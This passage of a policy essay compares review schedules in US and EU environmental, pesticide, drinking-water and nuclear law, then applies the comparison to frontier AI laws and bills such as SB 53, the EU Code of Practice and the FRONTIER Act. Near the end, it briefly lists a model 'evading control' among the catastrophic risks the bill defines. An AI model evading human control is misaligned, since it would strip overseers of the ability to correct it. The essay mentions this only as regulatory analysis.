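Reviewing only the technology saves EPA less than six months. In a combined review, modelling the risk and reviewing the technology together take two to six months. Drafting the rule, getting it approved, taking comments and answering them take at least two years, and EPA has to do all of that for either kind of review. For small emitters, EPA has to do only technology reviews, and it was late with 44 out of 50. It may have put those reviews off because small emitters attract less attention, but requiring only the easier review did not ensure that EPA finished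 on time.

Earthjustice says it had to sue before EPA finished reviewing a set of chemical manufacturers. The review of the small emitters among them was due in October 2017, and EPA issued the rule in 2026.

The other argument for technology reviews is that they keep a standard in line with improving practice. Evergreen Collaborative's *Accelerating the Clean Air Act's Innovation Engine* (2024) makes this case for a neighbouring part of the Act, the permits for large new plants. When one cement kiln installs a new control, officials must consider it for the next kiln. Wider use lowers the price, and eventually EPA can require the control nationally. A risk-based limit would not have this effect once plants met it, because nobody would have to ask whether they could do better.

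Evergreen, which campaigns for clean energy, admits that the permit system does not work this way in practice. Officials still rely on a draft manual from 1990 and on a database of control technologies that EPA seldom updates. A rule that requires "the best available" technology can still fall years behind if the officials applying it do not know what is available. Section 112 standards can also fall behind when EPA misses a review.

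A fixed calendar can also waste effort. A court ordered EPA to review its standards for spandex and semiconductor makers by October 2021. The groups that had sued eventually agreed to drop both reviews because neither standard applied to any plant in the country. A better schedule would let the regulator close a review with a short public explanation when an industry has disappeared or plainly has not changed.

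The main objection to technology reviews is that they can impose costs without much benefit. A regulator that asks only whether a better filter exists may require one for a pollutant that already harms almost nobody. Bakst argues that American air is now so clean that EPA pursues "marginal gains" at "massive costs". His example is the 2012 standard for power plants, which EPA expected to cost up to $9.6 billion a year, against benefits of $4 million to $6 million from reducing mercury and other toxic pollutants. EPA also counted much larger side benefits from cutting fine dust, but Bakst thinks the agency relies on these too heavily.

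This example does not fit the objection very well, because the 2012 rule was a first standard, not the result of a review. EPA can also consider cost in technology reviews, and it has rejected many controls on that basis. The 2024 limits for power plants are better evidence for Bakst, because their costs exceeded the benefits that EPA could put a dollar value on.

Bakst would let EPA decide whether and when to revise its rules. He thinks mandatory duties made sense in the 1970s, when people feared that a new agency would do too little, but that today's EPA is too eager to regulate. He may be right about EPA's other air rules, but the agency has not seemed eager under section 112. From 1970 to 1990, it could choose which toxic pollutants to list, and it listed eight. In 2021, even with deadlines in force, it had started work on fewer than a third of its overdue reviews. Giving EPA discretion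 here would mostly make its delays legal.

Another objection is that technology reviews could discourage companies from reporting improvements, or from looking for them at all. Suppose one of fifty plants finds a cheap way to cut its emissions from 4 tons a year to 2. If it tells EPA, the next review may produce a 2-ton limit for every plant, and the plant would no longer be allowed to let its emissions rise again.

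The objection is plausible, but section 112 weakens the incentive to hold back better controls in two ways. A technology review does not recalculate the floor, so one plant's success does not automatically bind the others. EPA can also compel companies to measure and report their emissions, as it did with pulp mills, instead of relying on voluntary surveys. Some companies also gain when the limit tightens, because they have already spent the money that their rivals must now spend. These companies have more to fear from a repeal than from a tighter limit, and Evergreen says that early adopters have lost out when a new administration rolled policies back. None of the audits measured how often companies hold back a better control, so the objection remains mostly theoretical.

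### Arguments over risk reviews

The case for a risk review is that it assesses the harm itself, which a technology review can miss when every plant already uses the best filter on the market.

A regulator that never measures harm also cannot tell whether its rules work. EPA could not show GAO how much its standards had reduced risk, and officials said this kept the programme a low priority within the agency. The programme's share of clean-air funding fell from 18–19 per cent in 2000–2003 to 12 per cent in 2005. EPA could claim larger health benefits for programmes aimed at smog, so those got the money. Risk estimates can therefore be useful even if they never change a limit, because they help a regulator decide which industries to look at first.

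Opponents answer that risk reviews are slow and depend on estimates that experts dispute. Emission data have long been poor. One of the Inspector General's earlier audits was titled *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments* (2007), and fifteen years later the review of hazardous-waste plants still stalled for lack of data. Estimates of potency are less certain than the emission data, even for benzene, and a company can reasonably object to paying for equipment on the basis of such estimates.

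The complaint that risk reviews are slow seems overstated. EPA spends most of a combined review collecting data and writing the rule, and it needs much of the same data to review the technology. EPA also no longer has to assess risk before setting technology standards, so a late or disputed risk estimate delays only the protection added beyond those standards.

Uncertainty is the better objection, though it matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose EPA's estimates could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. A plant with an estimated risk of 0.3 in a million would still be near or below EPA's goal of 1 in a million, and a plant at 600 would still be above its benchmark of 100. But a plant at 60 could have a true risk anywhere from 12 to 300, so EPA could not say which side of the benchmark it was on. Risk reviews work well for telling the first two plants apart,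 but much less well for setting a precise limit for the third, where the cost and performance of the available equipment may be a firmer guide.

### Should a regulator close the risk question?

If a regulator reviews risk only once, companies know that a later risk finding won't change what they must do. If a company installs a $10 million control device with a working life of twenty years, and a new risk finding makes it inadequate after eight, the company loses twelve years of use, worth about $6 million if the device's value declines evenly. A company that expects this may buy the cheapest device that meets today's limit, or build the plant somewhere else.

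Section 112 gives only part of this security, because technology reviews continue. A law can also protect investment by giving existing plants longer to comply, without ruling out further reviews. But if the owner may keep the old device until it wears out, the neighbours live with the higher risk for another twelve years.

It is unclear whether Congress meant the risk review to happen only once. The California court found nothing to suggest that anyone in Congress had considered whether EPA should repeat it. The Senate's bill had tied the review to the "initial" standard for each industry. That word disappeared when Congress rewrote the provision, and the judge thought it might have been "lost in the shuffle". He ruled that EPA did not have to repeat the review, but called the argument for repeat reviews reasonable in both law and policy.

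The first argument against reviewing risk only once is that new scientific evidence can emerge after the review. EPA's scientists concluded in 2010 that chloroprene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, was a likely carcinogen, and in 2016 they greatly raised their estimate of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide. The Intercept (2021) reported that EPA's Inspector General had found the agency was still not using the new risk values in its reviews of many industries that emit the two chemicals. The Inspector General wanted EPA to adopt written criteria for when new evidence should lead to a new risk review. By March 2022, EPA had not offered an acceptable plan.

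The list of regulated pollutants can change too. EPA added 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in 2022. When EPA next reviews the technology of an industry that emits the solvent, it must set a limit if none exists. But if the industry's risk review took place before 2022, that review did not cover the solvent, and EPA has no duty to check whether the combined risk is still acceptable.

Anyone who thinks a risk finding is out of date can petition EPA to change it and challenge EPA's answer in court. The California judge offered this as a remedy, but it can be slow, as the unanswered petition over pulp mills shows.

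The groups in the California case wanted a new risk review within eight years of every revision to a technology-based standard. A change in the evidence, or in the number of people exposed, would be a better trigger. Under the groups' rule, EPA would have had to reassess the risk after requiring better filters, when the risk had probably fallen, but not if a chemical turned out to be sixty times more potent and the filters had stayed the same.

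### How often is often enough?

Exposure can also grow slowly without any new discovery, as a plant raises its output or people build houses closer to it. A simple model shows how frequent and effective reviews must be to keep up with this growth. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real industry.

Suppose that the maximum individual risk near a plant grows by a fraction g each year, and that a review every T years removes a share r of whatever risk has built up. T years of growth multiply the risk by (1 + g)^T, and the review then multiplies it by (1 − r). The risk does not rise from one cycle to the next if:

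(1 + g)^T × (1 − r) ≤ 1

Take a slow-moving industry in which risk grows by 2 per cent a year and a review every eight years removes 20 per cent:

1.02^8 × 0.8 = 1.17 × 0.8 = 0.94

The product is below 1, so each review lowers the risk by more than it grew since the last one. A risk that starts at 40 in a million grows to about 47 by the eighth year, and the review then lowers it to 37.5. Without reviews, the risk would pass EPA's benchmark of 100 in a million after about 46 years.

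The table covers the same plant over 48 years and adds a regulator that reviews it only every 16 years. Each figure is the risk in chances per million, just after any review due that year.

| Year | No reviews | Every 16 years | Every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 16 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| 32 | 75 | 48 | 31 |
| 48 | 103 | 53 | 27 |

With these numbers, a review that removes 20 per cent must come at least every eleven years or so to stop the risk from rising. EPA has often taken longer, such as the eighteen years between its reviews of sterilizers. A review that changes nothing does no more good than a missed one, so a regulator that reviews on schedule but tightens the standard only every second time would get the results in the sixteen-year column.

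The condition also gives the minimum cut that each review must achieve, which is about 15 per cent at 2 per cent growth and eight-year intervals. The model assumes that every review can find another 20 per cent, but plants usually adopt the cheapest improvements first. If the first review removes 20 per cent, the second 15 and the third 11, the third no longer offsets the growth since the second. From then on, the regulator needs a new technology, more frequent reviews or a limit on growth.

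Technology reviews suit slow growth of this kind, because steady improvements in equipment can offset it and nobody has to calculate the risk each time. They are poorly suited to a sudden change in the evidence. If scientists found that the plant's main pollutant was five times as potent as they had thought, the estimated risk would jump from 40 to 200 in a million. If eight-year reviews kept removing 20 per cent while exposure grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take eleven cycles, or 88 years, to bring the risk below 100 in a million. A new risk review could require the whole reduction at once, regardless of cost.

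## How other safety laws schedule the same questions

Section 112 requires no further risk review after the first, a gap that other laws handle in different ways. American regulators must reassess the health risks from pesticides and from contaminants in drinking water and outdoor air at intervals of five to fifteen years. The European Union reviews factory technology on a cycle similar to section 112's, but local pollution limits can override the result. European nuclear operators reassess the whole plant every ten years, while the US nuclear regulator holds no such reviews and defends that choice at length.

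### Pesticides: one deadline for old approvals, then a fifteen-year cycle

American law limits how much pesticide residue may remain on food, and calls each limit a tolerance. By 1996 EPA had 9,721 tolerances in force, many based on older, looser standards. Congress set a stricter standard that year in the Food Quality Protection Act, which requires EPA to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the pesticide, including through drinking water and use at home. EPA must also add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe.

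Congress then ordered EPA to reassess every existing tolerance against the new test within ten years. It wanted a third of the work done in three years and two-thirds in six, starting with the pesticides that seemed most dangerous. By the final deadline in August 2006, EPA had decided on 9,637 tolerances, or 99 per cent. It called for revoking about 3,200 and changing about 1,200, together nearly half of the old limits. Many of the revoked tolerances covered uses that manufacturers had already given up.

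EPA has rarely kept to a schedule so well. The interim deadlines probably helped, because they kept EPA from leaving most of the work to the last few years, and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued in 1999 to hold EPA to them.

A company needs a registration to sell a pesticide, and the same Act requires EPA to review each registration every fifteen years. For residues on food, EPA applies the "no harm" test again. For other risks, such as harm to farm workers or bees, it weighs the damage against the economic and social benefits of using the pesticide.

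The manufacturer formally carries the burden of proof. EPA can order it to supply new studies and suspend the product if it refuses. If EPA tries to cancel a registration, the manufacturer has to show that the product should stay registered. But none of this happens until EPA acts. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) confirmed that pesticides whose reviews were unfinished could stay on the market.

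That notice came days before the deadline for the first round, which covered 726 cases, each a single pesticide or a group of related ones. Congress gave EPA four more years, until 1 October 2026. In April 2026 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, was opposing a farm-bill provision that would add another five years. On 22 September, nine days before the extended deadline, EPA announced a partnership to gather more evidence for its "ongoing" review of the weedkiller glyphosate.

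EPA's section 112 staff blamed missed deadlines partly on a shortage of money. The pesticide programme has its own income from yearly fees that companies pay for products on the market. EPA's *FY25 PRIA Annual Report* (2026) explains that these fees mainly pay for re-evaluating older chemicals. The reviews still ran late, and manufacturers have little reason to hurry EPA along because they lose nothing from a delay.

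Letting approvals expire is the obvious remedy, but it can leave much of the problem in place, because the law may have to extend them when a review is late. European pesticide approvals expire, usually after ten years for a first approval, but the European Commission has to extend them if the delay is not the applicant's fault. The law probably needs such a rule to avoid punishing companies for a slow regulator.

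### Drinking water and the rule against weaker protection

When EPA sets a limit under the Safe Drinking Water Act, it considers together the two questions that section 112 separates. It first sets a health goal, the level at which it expects no harm, with a margin of safety. It then sets the enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For most carcinogens the goal is zero, so the limit depends on what treatment plants can remove and what laboratories can measure.

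EPA must "review and revise, as appropriate" each drinking water regulation at least every six years. In the review it published in July 2024 (EPA 2024), the agency considered new evidence on health effects, whether laboratories could detect contaminants in smaller amounts, how often each contaminant occurs in water supplies, and whether treatment had improved. For some contaminants, EPA had new information but decided that a revision was not appropriate.

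EPA had published earlier results in July 2003, March 2010 and January 2017. The gaps therefore exceeded the six-year maximum by about eight to eighteen months, a short delay compared with those under section 112. But EPA meets the six-year duty by deciding whether a regulation needs revision, and the revision itself can take much longer. It decided in 2003 to revise its rule on coliform bacteria and finished in 2013.

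The Act also has a no-backsliding rule, under which a revised standard cannot be less protective than the one it replaces. According to EPA's *Safe Drinking Water Act Requirements for Six-Year Reviews*, each revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons".

Congress could have frozen the numerical limit but chose to refer to health, which creates an ambiguity when the science changes. Suppose that EPA limits a chemical to 5 micrograms per litre and later learns that it is half as potent as it had thought. Raising the limit to 10 would keep the risk at the level EPA originally meant to accept, but would double the risk people actually face at 5. The sentence leaves unclear whether the new limit must maintain the protection EPA intended or the protection people actually have.

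Congress used different wording in other environmental laws:

| Where the rule applies | What may not get weaker | Exceptions in the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking-water standards | Protection of people's health | None, but a looser number may be lawful if it protects health equally |
| Factory and sewage permits under the Clean Water Act | Certain discharge limits in the previous permit | Several, including a substantially altered plant, new information or a technical mistake |
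| Areas that still exceed an outdoor air-quality standard when EPA relaxes it | The controls that applied before | None |

Section 112 has no comparable rule for revised emission standards, so EPA could return power plants to their 2012 limits by arguing about cost and achievability, without having to show that people would be equally safe.

Under a no-backsliding rule, a regulator that tightens a limit on weak evidence, as EPA seems to have done for mercury from lignite plants, may be unable to correct the mistake. A cautious regulator may therefore wait for better evidence before tightening any limit. The Clean Water Act's exceptions address this problem, but each one also gives polluters a ground to argue for a weaker limit.

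The rule also does not stop a court from removing a standard entirely, which requires no revision. In 2024 EPA set its first limits on several PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The next year it asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel some of them, arguing that it had set them by an unlawful procedure.

### Air quality: a health test every five years

EPA sets nationwide limits on the outdoor concentration of six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine dust. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review these ambient standards every five years. Each standard must be "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider cost when setting a standard.

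This resembles the test that led to so little regulation under the original section 112, but an ambient standard does not itself impose requirements on any particular plant. Each state decides which sources must cut emissions and by how much, and it can consider cost in deciding. EPA can therefore set a strict limit without immediately closing an industry.

EPA must justify its decision whether it changes the standard or keeps it. An independent committee of seven members, including at least one doctor, reviews the science and advises EPA publicly. If EPA departs from the committee's advice, it must explain why.

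Reviews have often fallen behind, and people frequently sue to force them, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026). EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and next changed it in 2008, under a court order, making it ten times stricter. It finished reviews of particle pollution in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* looks more broadly at over 1,000 deadlines for all of the Act's main programmes on factories and other fixed sources. EPA missed 84 per cent of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

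EPA can also meet a deadline by doing less. The Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020) describes how EPA announced a faster process in 2018 and disbanded a specialist panel that had advised its staff on one of the pollutants. The Act lets the head of EPA choose the procedure. In December 2020, EPA finished its ozone review, about five years after the previous one, and kept both the ozone standard and the limits on fine dust. The next administration reopened the dust decision within months and in 2024 cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. A shorter process may have been adequate for ozone, but a deadline alone could not ensure a careful review of either pollutant.

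Bakst objects to the five-year cycle itself. He accepts that Congress does not require a stricter standard each time, but says the process has led to one. Places that met the old limit then appear dangerous even though their air has not changed. His complaint fits fine dust better than some other pollutants, because EPA left the health standards for nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide unchanged in 2018 and 2019.

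Some members of Congress want to hold reviews every ten years instead of every five. The House passed a bill to do this in July 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act Issues in the 115th Congress* (2018), and the *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024* (2024) proposed the same change. States need years to write plans and reduce emissions, so a five-year cycle can give them a new target before they have met the old one. It may be better to review the science every five years and give states longer to comply, because evidence of harm to people is useful even when the remedy takes time.

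### European factories: a technology cycle with a local override

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 covers large industrial sites such as power stations, steelworks, chemical plants and intensive farms. For each industry, the European Commission brings together governments, companies and environmental groups to write a reference document on the best available techniques. Its conclusions usually give the range of emission levels that plants achieve with those techniques. Governments vote on the conclusions, and national authorities must then set permit limits that keep each plant within the range.

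The Commission aims to update each document within eight years. Once it publishes new conclusions for a plant's main activity, the authority has four years to reconsider the permit, update it if necessary and make sure the plant complies. A technique proven just after one update could therefore take about twelve years to reach every permit.

The real delay can be longer. The Commission adopted a reference document for large combustion plants in 2006 and the next conclusions in 2017, so existing plants had until 2021 to comply with the new conclusions. The directive's introductory text states the eight-year interval as an aim, which gives campaigners a much weaker basis for suing than a Clean Air Act deadline does.

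An authority may allow emissions above the range if the cost of meeting it would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit because of the plant's location or technical features. Under a 2024 amendment, authorities must set the strictest limit that a plant can achieve within the range, and the operator must analyse whether it can meet the strictest end. This division of work is sensible because the operator knows its equipment better than the authority does, although the operator also has a reason to conclude that it can't meet the strictest end.

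Permitting authorities address the risk question locally. If the best available techniques would still leave the area in breach of an EU environmental quality standard, the authority must add further measures to the permit. It must also reconsider a permit when a quality standard changes or a plant causes especially serious pollution, without waiting for a new reference document.

An environmental quality standard applies to the air or water that people and wildlife encounter, whichever plant the pollution comes from. So the override can address the combined pollution from a cluster of factories, which EPA may miss when it reviews one source category at a time. But the override works only for pollutants that have a quality standard. The EU has air-quality standards for benzene and arsenic but none for ethylene oxide.

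### Nuclear power: ten-year reviews in Europe

EU nuclear law, as quoted by EU Monitor, requires the licence holder to reassess a plant's safety "systematically and regularly, at least every 10 years". Regulators call this a periodic safety review. The operator checks that the plant still meets its own design requirements, then looks for improvements, taking into account ageing, operating experience, recent research and new international standards.

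European law sets a safety objective for new reactors: their design must prevent accidents and avoid large releases of radioactive material if one occurs. Existing reactors do not have to meet this objective in full, but their operators must use it as a reference and make "reasonably practicable" improvements. In practice, an operator that wants to leave an old weakness alone has to explain to its regulator why fixing it would be unreasonable.

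Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, says the reviews are meant to find further safety improvements, with particular attention to ageing. A reactor can comply with every condition in a licence from 1980 and still fall well short of what a regulator would demand of a new reactor. Small modifications also accumulate over decades, and an inspector who checks each one separately may miss their combined effect.

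France has used these reviews to decide whether old reactors may keep running. French reactor licences have no fixed expiry date. In February 2021 the French regulator set conditions for 32 reactors to run for another ten years after their fourth review, which comes when a reactor is about forty years old. EDF, the state-owned operator, must move them towards the safety level of its newest design, but it may finish some of the work several years after the review.

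There is less independent evidence on whether these reviews happen on time across Europe. The European Commission (2022) relied mainly on member states' own reports when it analysed how those states apply the law.

### Why the US regulator does without them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. In *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, written for other countries under an international safety treaty, the NRC argues that its continuous oversight achieves the aims of a periodic review. Inspectors work at every site, and staff study accidents and equipment failures across the industry. When they find a problem, the NRC can change a plant's obligations immediately.

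The NRC took the same view in 1995, when it wrote its rules for renewing licences. It reasoned that the regulator should deal with a current safety problem right away, not save it for a scheduled review. The agency therefore mostly limits the safety part of a renewal to the ageing of long-lived components with no moving parts, such as the reactor vessel and pipes. It does not use a renewal to compare the whole design with current standards.

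Its other reason is predictability. Nuclear technology was changing quickly in the 1960s, and the NRC's predecessor needed a way to decide when owners should add better safety features to plants they were building or had already built. It issued the first backfit rule in 1970. A backfit is a change to a plant or its procedures that results from a new or reinterpreted requirement.

The current rule, eCFR's *Backfitting*, normally requires the NRC to show in a documented analysis that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the cost. The NRC does not have to meet this test if the change is needed to comply with existing requirements or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it regardless of cost.

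The NRC's backfit rule closely resembles EPA's two-step test for benzene, and the two have related origins. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), decided a week after the Vinyl Chloride case, the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule because it did not clearly keep cost out of decisions about adequate protection. The NRC issued the corrected version in 1988.

Suppose that a stronger flood barrier would halve the yearly chance of an accident at one plant, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The accident would cause $50 billion of harm, and the plant will run for another twenty years. Ignoring the lower value that economists give to future benefits, the barrier is worth:

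$50 billion × 0.000005 × 20 = $5 million

If the barrier costs $4 million, it passes the cost part of the test, although the NRC must still find that the extra protection is substantial. If the plant has only ten years left, the barrier is worth only $2.5 million, less than it costs, so it fails. The test therefore makes it harder to improve plants near the end of their lives, even if they are the furthest from modern standards.

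After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the NRC met or avoided this rule in several ways. An NRC table of orders shows that the agency justified more reliable vents for releasing pressure from the reactor building as necessary for adequate protection. When it later required vents that would also work during a severe accident, it relied on the cost test. For gauges showing the water level in spent-fuel pools, it used an administrative exemption and gave only qualitative reasons. It seems a cost test can be awkward even for a simple device if nobody can say how much the device lowers the chance of a disaster.

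The results also differed from those in Europe. Well before Fukushima, French and Swedish reactors had filters on their emergency vents to trap radioactive material. The NRC considered requiring them but decided against it in 2015, after its staff found too little benefit to justify the rule.

International experts who visited the NRC in 2010 concluded that its system sufficiently met the objectives of periodic reviews, and suggested that it study the results of reviews elsewhere. NRC staff examined a sample of foreign summary reports and concluded in 2015 that American methods would have caught the plant-specific problems described in them. The staff's conclusion is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because they already knew what the problems were.

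A country with periodic reviews can still act between them. After the Fukushima accident, European governments began special "stress tests" of their reactors in 2011 without waiting for their ten-year reviews. The US approach also allowed a quick response, and the NRC issued its first orders in March 2012, a year after the accident.

The American case for doing without a periodic review depends on thorough continuous oversight, which the NRC is reducing. Routine inspection hours would fall by 38 per cent under changes the agency adopted in 2025 and March 2026 and others it has proposed for security, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC says that plants have performed better since 2000 and that many of these inspections found little. Even if so, inspections that find little also provide the assurance that the NRC offers in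 place of a periodic review.

The NRC also proposed in July 2026 to lengthen licence renewals from twenty years to forty. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gives December as the expected date for a final rule. A European operator running a reactor for eighty years would complete seven ten-year reviews before closing it. An American operator now needs two renewals over the same period, at years 40 and 60, and could need only one under the proposal. Fewer inspections and renewals strengthen the argument for an occasional review of the whole plant.

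### Comparing the schedules

| Schedule | Trigger and interval | Test | Who must make the case | Direction of change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticide tolerances | New law; once, within 10 years | Reasonable certainty of no harm | Manufacturer | Either way | 99% done by the deadline |
| US pesticide registrations | Calendar; every 15 years | No harm from residues; other risks weighed against benefits | Manufacturer, once EPA acts | Either way | First deadline moved from 2022 to 2026 |
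| US drinking water | Calendar; every 6 years | As close to the health goal as feasible | EPA | Health protection may not fall | Recent reviews 8 to 18 months over |
| US air quality | Calendar; every 5 years | Health with a margin of safety, ignoring cost | EPA | Either way, but controls stay where air exceeds a relaxed standard | Often years late |
| EU industrial permits | New reference document, about every 8 years, then 4 years for permits; also local pollution | Best available techniques, or stricter if local quality requires | Authority, with the operator analysing the strictest limit | Usually tighter | 11 years between documents for large combustion plants |
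| European nuclear plants | Calendar; every 10 years | Reasonably practicable improvements, judged against current standards | Operator | Usually tighter | Mostly self-reported |
| US nuclear plants | New information or an accident; no fixed interval | Adequate protection at any cost; beyond it, a substantial gain worth the cost | NRC for new requirements | Either way | First orders a year after Fukushima |

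How soon a better technology becomes mandatory depends on the compliance period as well as the review interval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)*, water suppliers generally have three years to comply with a new regulation and may get up to two more. If a better treatment appears just after a six-year review, suppliers may not have to use it for nine to eleven years, even if EPA takes no time to write the rule.

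The European rules for factories combine scheduled reviews with a trigger for new evidence more neatly than the other laws do, because a change in an environmental quality standard can reopen a permit between technology reviews.

The burden of proof matters most when a review is late. Under American pesticide law, the company must defend its product but can keep selling it while EPA's review is overdue. A European nuclear operator must do the review itself, so it breaks the law if it does nothing. Legislators who want reviews on time could give the work to the party that has the information and would lose something by missing the deadline. The regulator would then need enough expertise to find weaknesses in a company's own review.

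Unlike a rule that freezes particular controls, the drinking-water wording on the direction of change lets a regulator replace an expensive treatment with a cheaper one that protects people equally well. But the regulator has to measure protection to know that it has not fallen, which requires the uncertain risk estimates that technology-based standards let it avoid.

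## What frontier AI laws and bills already schedule

A European nuclear operator reviews its own plant, but it must use standards written by others and satisfy a regulator. Most frontier AI laws let the developer write the standard as well as conduct the review. That standard is the developer's safety framework, its written protocol for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models.

A yearly duty to review the framework has much weaker effects than section 112's technology review, though the two look similar. For example, a developer might promise in its framework that five outside biologists will test whether each new model helps people make weapons. At the yearly review, the company could raise the number to ten, leave it at five, or cut it to two because the tests delayed its last launch, and any of these would fulfill its duty. When a regulator reviews a standard, the result binds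 all developers, including those that would have preferred no change.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Covered companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also report to the state's emergency office, normally every three months, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but a weak framework is not in itself a violation.

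California's law requires one recurring review by a public body. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The legislature would have to pass any change.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, so it also has developers review their own frameworks every year. New York requires reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A new office within New York's financial regulator will oversee the law.

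From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an outside party. An auditor could catch a company that promised five biologists and hired two, but finding that shortfall would not show whether five were enough. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the state laws necessary steps but objects that they do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

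### Europe's moving standard

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model with methods that reflect the state of the art, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

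The Code applies "state of the art" to the whole safety framework and uses the phrase to mean more than accepted best practice. Such a standard tightens whenever practice improves, without an amendment. But as with American permits for large new plants, it works only if officials keep up with the technology. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, would need to know what the leading companies do and be willing to tell one that it has fallen behind.

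A company that signs must assess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate or that staff are not following it.

The Code also requires each company that signs it to decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable, using criteria set in advance and allowing a margin for error. These criteria are usually levels of capability, such as the point at which a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has added enough protection. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict or withdraw it. The company sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on each model. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

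Among the laws already in force, this comes closest to a residual-risk review, and it repeats sixteen times as often as section 112's technology review. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, as if EPA had let each benzene plant set its own limit and then checked the plant's calculations. The AI Office can object to lax criteria, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How strict the review is therefore depends largely on how hard the AI Office presses developers to tighten their criteria.

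The Act schedules the regulator's own reviews more loosely. The Commission can change the computing threshold when advances in technology make it outdated, and the AI Office is to encourage revision of the Code as appropriate, but the Act sets no fixed interval for either task. The Commission must report on the Act as a whole by August 2029 and every four years after that.

### A yearly review of minimum requirements

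In July 2026 two members of Congress, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a bill that would give a federal regulator a review of its own. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size and adds duties at each step:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
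| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; review it yearly; pay for a yearly compliance audit; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

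A developer counts as "very large" only if it meets both financial tests, so a company that spent $20 billion on development before earning $5 billion would not need a verifier, however capable its models were.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law's enactment. The Under Secretary would then review them at least once a year and make any updates that the official "determines to be necessary or appropriate". Section 112 also requires a regulator to review its standards, but only at least once every eight years.

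However, the instruction is less detailed than the one EPA must follow, and it does not mention developments in practices or technology. Congress would set no minimum standard and no rule against weakening the requirements, so an Under Secretary could use the yearly review to weaken them. The words "or appropriate" also leave more discretion than "as necessary" alone, the wording that let the D.C. Circuit make EPA fill the gaps in its pulp-mill standard.

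The bill also leaves unclear how demanding the minimum requirements can be. They must at least cover the topics that every framework has to address, such as how the company sets its risk thresholds, secures its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and responds to incidents. Officials might require only that each framework describe the company's testing, or they might specify which tests count and how well a safeguard must perform in them. Only the second approach would produce a technology-based standard like section 112's.

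Every two years the Under Secretary would also review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that decide whom the law covers, and could raise them but not lower them. Inflation and rising budgets justify higher thresholds over time, but developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, a trend the Under Secretary would have to consider. If training became ten times as efficient, a company could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover the new model.

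### What a verifier would decide

The Under Secretary would license private companies and non-profit groups as independent verification organizations to assess the risk. A verifier would examine a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, for models used internally as well as those on sale, and judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

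Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The more useful a model is, the more catastrophic risk its developer may therefore impose on the public. EPA cannot consider such benefits in the first step of the benzene test.

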